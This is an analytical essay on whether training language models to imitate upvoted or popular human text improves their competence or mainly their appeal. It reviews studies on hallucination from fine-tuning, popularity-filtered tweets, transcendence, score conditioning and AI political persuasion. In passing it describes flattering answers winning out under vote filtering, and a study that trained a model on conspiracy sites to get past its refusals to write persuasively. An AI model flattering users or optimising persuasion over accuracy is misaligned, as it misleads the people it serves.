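In supervised fine-tuning, the model incurs a penalty at every token of an example answer. The penalty is larger the less probable the model thought the token that the person really wrote:

penalty for one answer = −Σ log p(next token | question, answer so far)

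Training makes this sum smaller. Tokens that set the tone and tokens that state a fact count in exactly the same way.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 top-voted answers. They all open with the same confident phrase, and each contains a different fact that the model does not know. Raising the probability of the phrase from 5% to 50% lowers the training penalty by 2.3 on every answer, or 2,300 in total. Raising the probability of one fact from 0.1% to 50% lowers the penalty by 6.2, but only on one answer. Doing this for all 1,000 facts would lower it by 6,200, so with enough training the model will learn them too. But it learns the phrase first, because all 1,000 answers push the network in the same direction, while each fact needs its own adjustment. The phrase also helps predict the next answer, which a memorised fact usually doesn't.

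This example leaves out what the model has already learned. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning can bring out that knowledge fairly easily. So the effect of imitating a popular answer depends largely on whether the model has already learned the substance of that answer or only the writer knows it.

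*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied models trained to copy ChatGPT instead of people. With more training examples, the models' style came closer to ChatGPT's. Human evaluators rated the models well because their answers were fluent, confident and well structured. But training on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers did not improve the models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and made some worse. Models trained on examples aimed at that test came much closer to ChatGPT's score. Copying ChatGPT broadly therefore transferred mostly its style, though targeted imitation could transfer competence in a narrow area.

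Copying stronger models has worked much better since then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, and the small models became far better at competition mathematics. Those examples included the working as well as the answer, whereas a popular forum answer often gives only the conclusion. DeepSeek had also filtered the examples for correctness by throwing out working that led to a wrong result.

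### Copying confidence without the knowledge behind it

An imitator has a further problem when the expert knew something that it does not. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains this with a standard identity from probability theory ("behaviour cloning" is another name for plain imitation):

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all values of h

Here x is what the expert writes, and h is what the expert knew but the model cannot observe. A model that reproduces P(x) exactly behaves as if it had picked a value of h at random, weighted by probability, and then written what an expert who knew that value would write.

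Suppose the right command for deleting duplicate rows depends on which of two database programs the person uses. The expert knows which one from an earlier conversation. The model lacks that information and assigns a 70% probability to the first program. Expert answers state a command without hesitation, so an exact imitator gives the first command 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, both confidently. If its estimate is accurate, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always gave the more likely command. Its answers also never include a question about which program the person uses, because the experts had no need to ask.

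Gao thinks the worst part of this failure is that nothing in the answer shows it was a guess. He expects the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because imitation doesn't reward a model for being calibrated, meaning as confident as its information justifies. Conversely, a model with more information than its demonstrator will imitate the demonstrator's ignorance, which wastes the model's ability but is usually less dangerous.

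In a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied a similar argument to factual knowledge. If a model has already learned that *Star Wars* is science fiction, fine-tuning it on that answer teaches it to give correct answers. But if it has never been trained on the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, fine-tuning it on that title teaches it to answer questions even when it hasn't learned the answer. Both training examples are correct. The people who write such examples usually can't tell which effect they will have, because they don't know what the model has already learned.

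Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, took up this argument after wondering why reinforcement learning worked better than learning from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can penalise a wrong guess, which imitation never does. Schulman wanted to use demonstrations to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to express it. He added that the reinforcement learning then in use relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". His approach therefore needs a judge who can recognise a wrong guess.

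The argument counts against imitating upvoted work even when voters choose well. The best answers tend to come from people who know things the model does not, so training it to copy only those answers can make it guess more. The invented evidence in the LessWrong anecdote fits this pattern.

### Correct answers that the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's argument directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The researchers used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?".

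The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They put each question to it in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was true for 36% of the questions. They grouped the rest by how reliably the model's top answer was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

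The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown examples had done clear damage. A simple formula fitted the results well:

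test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. The harm also spread to types of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning unfamiliar facts about where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. This suggests that the model had picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge.

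The table gives test accuracy for models that trained on only one kind of fact.

| How well the model knew the training facts beforehand | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Top answer sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only random samples ever correct | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% |

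On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, the loss was larger than the last row shows. Training on unknown facts for 50 passes lowered accuracy on these questions to 55.8%, from 95.6% with early stopping.

Early stopping or leaving out the unknown facts avoids most of this. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a training set where half the questions were unknown to the model. With early stopping, the model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. Many users would accept fewer correct answers in exchange for far fewer wrong ones, but people voting on the answers might not.

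The experiment used one model, now old, and answers of a few words. Forum answers mix many facts with advice and explanation, so the effect could well be different there. But later work has found similar effects. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses it saw with unfamiliar training examples. If those responses were confident and specific, its guesses will tend to be as well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

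Another experiment, by Lin and colleagues, is closer to the case of a better-informed demonstrator. According to Gekhman and colleagues, one model was trained on text that a pre-trained model had written unaided, and another on text written with access to retrieved documents. The second model was less factual, presumably because the documents contained facts it did not know.

Developers have acted on these findings. For Llama 3, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pre-training. A developer who filters by votes could likewise drop popular answers that contain facts the model didn't learn in pre-training. That would reduce guessing but also discard the answers with the most new information. The remaining answers would mainly help the model use what it has already learned.

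### Further training on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that had drawn strong reactions and measured how the models' abilities changed. They started from a million public posts on Twitter (now X) from 2021 to 2023. The popular set contained posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The comparison set contained posts longer than 100 tokens with no engagement. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens.

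Four small models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were trained further on one set or the other by predicting the next token. Each was then briefly fine-tuned on the same examples of following instructions, a step called instruction tuning. Across the four, the popular posts led to worse reasoning and handling of long texts, by an average of more than 0.3 standard deviations. This is a fairly small effect by the usual conventions, and an average over four models is imprecise.

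Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, its accuracy when prompted to reason step by step was 72.1% after training on only the comparison posts. As the share of popular posts in the mixture rose to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, accuracy fell to 71.2%, 69.3%, 64.1% and 57.2%. On a task of picking out the most common words in a long text, its score was 83.7 with only comparison posts and 52.3 with only popular ones. Qwen3 4B, the least sensitive model, lost 1.3 points on the science questions.

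Long posts that nobody reacted to are an odd baseline, since no developer would train on only those. Xing and colleagues therefore also trained Llama 3 8B on random tweets and on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages.

| Further training text | Science questions, with reasoning | Long-text tests, overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long tweets with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
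| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The comparison between popular and random tweets is the most relevant to approval-filtered imitation, because it is the closest to comparing filtered with unfiltered data. Training on popular tweets lowered scores by 9.6 points more than training on random tweets did on the science questions, and by 5.4 points more on the long-text tests. Random tweets still produced 17.5 of the 22.9 points lost on the long-text tests, so most of that loss did not depend on selecting popular tweets. Training on ordinary web pages also lowered the science score by more than ten points, so part of the fall in reasoning comes from further training of any kind.

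Popularity and length also have separate effects. When Xing and colleagues selected posts only by length, the short ones lowered the science score by 10 points relative to the long ones. When they selected only by popularity, the popular posts lowered it by 16.6 points relative to those with no engagement, so the shortness of popular posts does not fully explain the harm to reasoning. On the long-text tests, length had the larger effect, lowering scores by 16.9 points, compared with 13.7 for popularity.

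Most of the errors came from skipped reasoning. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the wrong answers by type and found that after training on popular tweets, the model had answered without any reasoning in 84% of them. In a second analysis in the appendix, the figure was 74.8%, compared with 29.8% for a model trained on posts selected only for being short. The model seems to have learned this style from the tweets, since a popular tweet states its point without explaining the reasoning. Skipped reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy on the same questions also fell, from 46.2% to 41.6%, in a version of the test that did not ask for reasoning.

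The damage was hard to undo. Instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, ten times the original number, still left the model 17.3 points below its baseline on the science questions. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers made them worse, but criticism from GPT-4o mini helped a good deal.

The models may have picked up some of the tone as well. Popular tweets contained more insults and anger than the comparison posts, and their writers talked more about themselves. On a personality questionnaire, Llama 3 8B scored 2.2 out of 100 for psychopathy before training, 39.7 after training on the comparison posts and 75.7 after training on the popular tweets. But Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed close to zero throughout.

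The size of the effect depends heavily on the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment during training. At one-tenth of the usual rate, the gap between training on popular posts and training on comparison posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3 on the long-text tests. Larger models may also be affected. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost five points on the harder science questions after training on popular posts, but it was compared only with the original model, so some of the loss may come simply from further training.

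A larger problem for the objection is that nobody liked these tweets for solving a science problem. They contained little competence to copy, so the experiment can't show that a model fails to copy competence when it is there. By contrast, popular answers on programming forums often contain working code. Longer answers also tend to do better on Stack Overflow, so filtering by votes there would not select for brevity. The study also didn't measure persuasion. It is good evidence that filtering by popularity can be harmful when the audience wants entertainment, but weak evidence about audiences who want a command that works.

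### Evidence that popular examples help

LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known case in favour of vote-filtered examples. They fine-tuned it on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and Gekhman and colleagues describe the result as a competitive assistant. Of these examples, 400 were highly voted Stack Exchange answers that Zhou and colleagues also filtered for length and style. In a separate test, they found that smaller models trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers were rated more helpful than those trained on unfiltered ones. ChatGPT gave the ratings, however, so the test measured how helpful another model judged the answers to be, not whether they were correct.

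Zhou and colleagues suggested that LIMA succeeded because a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style or format. This suggests that popular examples can do only limited harm, but it doesn't support the view that they make a model more competent. If fine-tuning changes little except style, a model trained on the most upvoted answers gains their appeal while its competence stays about the same, as claim (c) predicts.

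Gekhman and colleagues think fine-tuning does more than this. In their experiment, training on facts that the model sometimes got right worked better than training on facts it always got right. On test questions that the model had sometimes got right before training, accuracy was 69.9% with the first set and 60.1% with the second. Both sets used the same answer format, so the choice of examples must have affected how well the model used its knowledge. Popular answers could therefore make a model more competent without teaching it new facts. But the useful examples were the ones this particular model only sometimes got right, and voters can't know which those are.

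*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) describes a more recent method that learns from what a community accepts, without labels for better and worse answers. The method starts with responses that a community has let stand or engaged with. It turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar responses lie close together. To score a new response, it measures how densely the accepted responses from the most similar conversations cluster around it. It then trains a model to prefer responses in dense regions to those in sparse ones.

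Gerard and Volkova report that human annotators, subject experts and AI judges preferred the resulting model's responses to those of models built with ordinary fine-tuning or prompting. The test communities included support groups for people with eating disorders and Russian-language forums that document armed conflict. The evaluation asked whether responses seemed appropriate and authentic for the community, and an earlier check compared the density scores with Reddit users' votes. Neither directly tested whether responses were true, although experts may well have marked down those they knew to be false. Gerard and Volkova also say that acceptance describes how a community behaves and should not count as an endorsement. The score can clearly miss factual errors. A reply about duplicate rows with one wrong word in the command would probably lie almost exactly where the correct reply does,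 and get nearly the same score.

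## How an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

A perfect copy of a group of people is no better than the group, so claim (b), that the model goes beyond its human sources, needs a mechanism. Cunningham derives five:

- Noise: people make different mistakes, and a model that consistently gives the typical answer avoids many of them.
- Specialisation: people mostly write about what they know, so a model can sound like a hydrologist on rivers and like an entomologist on insects.
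- Interpolation: a model can combine what different people know and answer a question that none of them could.
- Priors: a model may extrapolate from the same observations differently from people, and sometimes better.
- Tacit knowledge: people recognise many things that they can't explain or produce. A model that has learned to predict their judgments can put that knowledge to new uses.

Cunningham also defines four grades of "superhuman", using squared error (the distance from the truth, multiplied by itself). Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate two quantities. Ann gets the first exactly right and is 4 too high on the second. Ben is 2 too high on the first and exactly right on the second.

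| Grade | The model's average squared error must be no larger than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's errors | 5 |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answers | 2.5 |
| Strong | the error of the best person | 2 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | 0 |

The medium and strong grades have no fixed order. If Ben had been 4 too high instead of 2, the averaged answers would have had an error of 4 and the best person an error of 8. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three grades by removing noise and combining expertise. The super-strong grade requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge, and in 2023 he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could. Newer systems don't settle whether imitation alone can reach this grade, because their training goes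 beyond imitation.

The same grades apply to persuasion. The objection to approval-filtered imitation is strongest if a model reaches a higher grade in persuasion than in competence, for instance if it is more persuasive than the best writer on a forum but more accurate than only the average one.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the noise route. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms the best of its demonstrators, and they begin by proving that an exact imitator can't do this if every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. With k demonstrators, the model learns the average of their habits:

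f(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to question x. The model's expected result is the average of the demonstrators' results, so it can't be higher than the best demonstrator's.

A model can get around this limit through its temperature, which controls how random its choices are. At temperature 1, it gives each answer as often as it learned to. At a lower temperature T, the usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes likely answers more likely. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer. This works like a vote among the demonstrators in which the answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best demonstrator at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the winner of this vote does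 better on average than that demonstrator.

The researchers tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three small models to predict the next move, one each on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at sampling temperatures between 0.001 and 1.5.

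At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This is a large gain for the model capped at 1000, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the available points in their games. The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its cap.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. A weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them avoids many blunders. For the model with the lowest cap, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

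Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not play like an erratic 2000-rated player. The moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions, such as openings. If they are right, a strict vote filter may raise the standard of the examples but remove some of the variety that lets a model improve on them. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

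### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 40% of demonstrators answer a question correctly and the rest split evenly over six wrong answers, 10% each. The right answer is the most common, so a model that imitates them always gives it when sampled at a temperature near zero, even though most demonstrators were wrong.

Suppose 45% of the demonstrators give the same flattering wrong answer, 40% give the right one, and the other 15% are split evenly among three other wrong answers. The demonstrators know as much as before, but the model now always gives the flattering answer.

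| Temperature | Scattered errors: model is right | Shared error: model is right | Shared error: model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% | 76% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when experts' errors are scattered, using facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. After training on text from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, models were about as accurate as the experts. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote among them can't guarantee the same improvement.

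A vote filter can make one of many scattered errors the most common answer. If one of the six wrong answers in the first case is flattering, and the filter keeps it five times as often as any other answer, then 36% of the remaining answers are flattering and 29% are right. A model that imitates them at a temperature near zero always gives the flattering answer, even though only one person in ten gave it.

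The filter can just as easily help. In the second case, if voters' taste makes the filter keep right answers 1.2 times as often as flattering ones, the ratio of right to flattering answers changes from 40:45 to 48:45, and the model is always right. A small preference among voters can have a very large effect once a developer also lowers the temperature.

Whether the noise route favours competence or appeal depends on which habits the demonstrators share. They probably make different careless mistakes but share the habits that win votes, because everyone on a forum writes for the same audience. If most popular answers sound confident, a model at low temperature will sound confident nearly every time, even when its facts are wrong. This is an inference from the theory, since neither study measured tone.

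Averaging could also make writing less persuasive. A memorable comparison or a well-chosen story is not the most common choice, so a vote removes it along with the mistakes. Averaging should do more to make a model's writing reliably pleasant than to make it brilliant.

Language models also apply the temperature to one token at a time, so the vote differs from a vote on whole answers. If people phrase the right answer in ten different ways, but everyone who gives a wrong answer uses the same words, its first word can get the most votes. In principle, this gives slogans an advantage over careful explanations.

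### Pooling specialists and pooling persuaders

The proof that an exact imitator can't beat its best demonstrator assumes that all demonstrators are equally likely to answer any given question. In reality, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform both only if

average of [(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here rₐ is how well expert a does on a question, gₐ is the probability that a wrote the answer to it, and r_b and g_b are the same quantities for expert b. The average is over all the test questions. In other words, the experts must tend to write more on the questions where they are better.

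Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of law and cryptography questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, an exact imitator scores 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%), with no change in sampling temperature. If they write equal amounts in both fields, the imitator scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 42%.

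In the experiments with fictional facts, the experts' knowledge was concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The model did better when the experts kept more closely to their own areas.

Upvotes could help here if readers reward specialists, as they seem to on Stack Overflow. But Cunningham warns that the most talkative people are sometimes the least accurate, for example on conspiracy theories and partisan politics. If those people also win the most votes, filtering by upvotes gives them more influence.

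A model can also learn to infer a writer's skill without labels. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained only to predict the text of chess games. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 far better than the same kind of classifier applied to an untrained network. A language model might similarly learn which writers sound expert, or which a particular audience likes.

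Imitating many specialists mainly makes a model competent in more subjects, since knowing law doesn't help it write a better command for deleting duplicate rows. Persuasive techniques may transfer more easily. Conceding a point before disagreeing, or starting with a concrete case, can work on almost any topic, and a single reply can use techniques from several writers. Imitating many persuasive writers might therefore improve every persuasive reply.

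That difference is an inference, and I doubt its size for three reasons. Facts persuade people too, so a model that has pooled knowledge can also argue better. Techniques that work separately may clash when one reply uses all of them. A good human persuader has usually read other persuaders, and may already have pooled many of their techniques.

### Combining knowledge that no one person has

Interpolation is harder than specialisation. Abreu and colleagues tested interpolation with questions that needed two facts from different experts, such as where someone was born and which country that place is in. No expert knew both. A model with a billion parameters recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the combined questions, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the phrasing in the training data raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out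 the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

The last result suggests that answers that show their reasoning help a model combine knowledge. If voters prefer conclusions without reasoning, as readers of popular tweets seem to, keeping only the most upvoted answers will remove some of these helpful examples.

Combining a style with a subject seems easier. Cunningham's examples include a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which models write readily and probably nobody could write without help. He also cites a study in which GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. GPT-3 could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. These examples suggest that a model could also write any content, right or wrong, in a winning style, but they don't show how persuasive the result would be.

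Cunningham's only example for priors is hypothetical. Suppose a model trains on centuries of astronomical records and learns a cycle in them that no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model predicts what a person would say, mistakes included. If the user instead gives it the start of an observation record for that date, it may predict the planet's true position. Imitating human answers can therefore keep a model from using what it has learned.

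A model could also pick up unnoticed patterns in what persuades people, if its training text records how readers responded. Filtering by votes makes this harder, because the model has to compare successes with failures to learn what made the difference. Pre-training supplies some failures, so the filter doesn't make this impossible. Nobody seems to have tested whether a pure imitator gains more from its priors in science or in rhetoric.

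Tacit knowledge is the route most clearly connected to persuasion, and persuasive text is one of Cunningham's examples. People can often recognize a convincing text without knowing how to write one. A computer that has learned their judgments can search many possible texts for one they would find more convincing than anything they could write.

Choosing training examples by upvotes captures some of the voters' tacit taste, but a model that only copies those examples doesn't search for better answers. To surpass the people it imitates, it needs something like best-of-n selection with a reward model. What this search improves depends on whose judgments the reward model learned. Experienced doctors may sense the right diagnosis before they can justify it, and a reward model trained on their judgments would improve the imitator's competence. One trained on forum votes would mostly improve its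 appeal, along with whatever competence readers can recognise.

### Asking for a higher score than anyone received

A developer can also attach a score to each training example and later ask the model for an output with a particular score, a method known as score conditioning. *Decision Transformer* (2021) used it on records of video games and simulated robots. The request for high-karma LessWrong comments was an informal version of this method. This raises the question of what happens when someone asks for a score higher than any person achieved.

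Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what an exact score-conditioned imitator does. For answers to questions, their formula becomes

P(y | x, s) = P(y | x) × P(s | x, y) / P(s | x)

Here s is the requested score. The model starts from how often people write each answer and gives more weight to answers that tend to receive that score. If no answer to the question could have received that score, P(s | x) is zero and the formula is undefined. A real network's output then depends on how it happens to extrapolate, because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, training does not constrain its behaviour there.

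Luck can lead a model to choose a worse answer even when the requested score appears in the data. Suppose a careful answer always gets 50 votes, while a joke gets 1,000 votes one time in a hundred and none otherwise. The joke averages 10 votes, but a model asked for 1,000 votes will always tell the joke. Brandfonbrener and colleagues can guarantee good results only when the data include the requested score and outcomes depend very little on chance, whereas forum votes depend heavily on it.

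One advantage of score conditioning over filtering is that the model also learns from low-scoring examples. *Decision Transformer* compares it with imitating only the top 10% of the data. On the robot tasks, where data were plentiful, the two methods scored about the same on average (56.1 and 56.7). On the video game Pong, with little data, score conditioning reached 106 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, and the filtered imitator reached 2.5.

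Asking a model for a higher score than any in its training data has given mixed results. The Decision Transformer sometimes beat the highest score in its data on one game, Seaquest. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, requested increasingly high scores on a simulated walking robot. With the weakest dataset, a simpler network did sharply worse once the requested score was well above those in the data, while the Decision Transformer's performance levelled off. The Decision Transformer seems to have ignored the requested score when it was unfamiliar. When the researchers merged that score with the rest of the input so that the Decision Transformer could not ignore it, its performance fell too.

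A model can also fall short of a skill level that appears in its training data. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games labeled with the players' ratings. When they asked it for 2500-level play and always took its most probable move, it performed at only 2260 against opponents rated around 2500. A version of Allie that also searched through possible continuations performed at 2528. Expert moves depend partly on calculation that the record of a game doesn't show, much as a forum answer leaves out the testing behind it.

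Asking a model for a certain quality of work has no effect if its training never connected the words in the request to that quality. The chess model in *CHSM8* (2026) follows descriptions of playing style, but it plays equally well whether it is prompted for strong play, the play of an 800-rated player, or deliberately bad play. None of the descriptions in its training accompanied weak games.

Experiments with text suggest that models extrapolate some qualities much better than others. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, trained small models on sentences of up to 20 words and asked for sentences of 21 to 30 words. The best method produced exactly the right length every time. When they trained models on reviews with two to five stars and asked for one-star reviews, the best method succeeded only 37% of the time.

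In *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reviews with two to four stars. Their score-conditioned model rewrote reviews to meet targets within that range 77% of the time, but met more extreme targets only 21.5% of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model, which had trained only on small edits. Another method made ten small edits in a row, each time keeping the best of five candidates according to a scoring model, and met the extreme targets 61% of the time. This method works because a small step towards stronger sentiment looks similar whatever the starting level. For example, the researchers note that a writer can strengthen a sentiment by adding adverbs of degree, such as "very".

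The same procedure was less successful at improving a virus protein for use in gene therapy. It trained only on variants with fitness scores below zero, then started from a natural protein that scored zero. A separate model estimated that 22% of its proposals scored above zero and 3.6% above one. The comparison with the reviews is loose because the scales differ.

A model may extrapolate best when it can do more of the same. It can write a longer answer, praise the reader more or sound more certain, but it can't improve a command that already works in the same way. If so, asking for more votes than any person received would push appeal past the human range sooner than competence. This is an inference from small models, and a classifier rather than human readers judged the sentiment of their reviews. Exaggerated praise may also put people off, so a text whose tone goes beyond the human range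 can be less persuasive.

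## Experiments that trained models on persuasive successes

Claim (b) predicts that a model trained on winning texts will become more persuasive than the people who wrote them. Researchers can test something close to this by training a model to copy texts that changed people's minds, then measuring how much it changes the minds of new people. In the largest such test, this training barely made the model more persuasive, but using a trained judge to choose among several drafts helped a good deal.

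### Copying successful conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model for two to ten turns, and then rated the proposal again. The model tried to win support for the proposal, using one of eight strategies such as telling stories or presenting evidence. A control group chatted about harmless topics such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average ratings after the chat.

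The researchers took the training examples from the first experiment, leaving out all conversations with the six weakest models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final rating from the initial rating, the topic, and details such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction (a filter with q = 0.25) and trained on 9,270 of them.

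In the second experiment, they fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on these conversations, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. When using the reward model, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most.

| Method | Effect with the small model | Effect with the large model |
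|---|---|---|
| No training for persuasion | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Copying successful conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Choosing among replies | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Averaged over both models, copying added 0.26 points. If copying had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.69, so the experiment was large enough to show that a gain of even one point is unlikely. Choosing among replies added 2.32 points.

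The University of Oxford's summary of the study, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), attributes gains of up to 51% to fine-tuning and reward modelling together. But that figure matches the small model's rise from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which came from the reward model alone.

The small model was copying better persuaders than itself. GPT-4o wrote most of the training conversations, and in the same experiment it shifted opinions by about 8.5 points. After training on those conversations, the small model shifted opinions by 6.7 points, still less than GPT-4o.

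Copying also raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, while choosing among replies lowered it by 2.22. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Copying improved accuracy somewhat but persuasion hardly at all, which is nearly the opposite of what the objection predicts. But the filter had removed the weakest models' conversations, and larger models tended to be more accurate, so the Llama models may have become more accurate just by copying better-informed models. The experiment can't settle this because no group talked to a model trained on unselected conversations from the same sources.

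It also differs from approval-filtered imitation in two ways. AI models wrote the examples, so there was no human level to surpass. The researchers also selected conversations by measured changes in opinion, which should identify persuasive text better than upvotes do. If this filter added so little, a filter based on upvotes would probably add less, unless popular human writing contains techniques the models had not learned.

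A smaller trial did find a gain from copying. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Fine-tuning it further on a set of arguments published by Anthropic made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, but that set included unsuccessful arguments too. Then training the model to prefer arguments that had moved readers a lot over arguments that had moved them little added just 0.03 standard deviations.

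So the model benefited from learning to argue, but learning which arguments had won added no measurable benefit. With about 175 people in each group, the trial could have missed an extra gain of up to roughly 0.24 standard deviations. Oddly, GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and personal details about the reader.

### What the persuasive conversations had in common

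In the British experiments, the most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to present facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling did no better than the plain instruction. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse.

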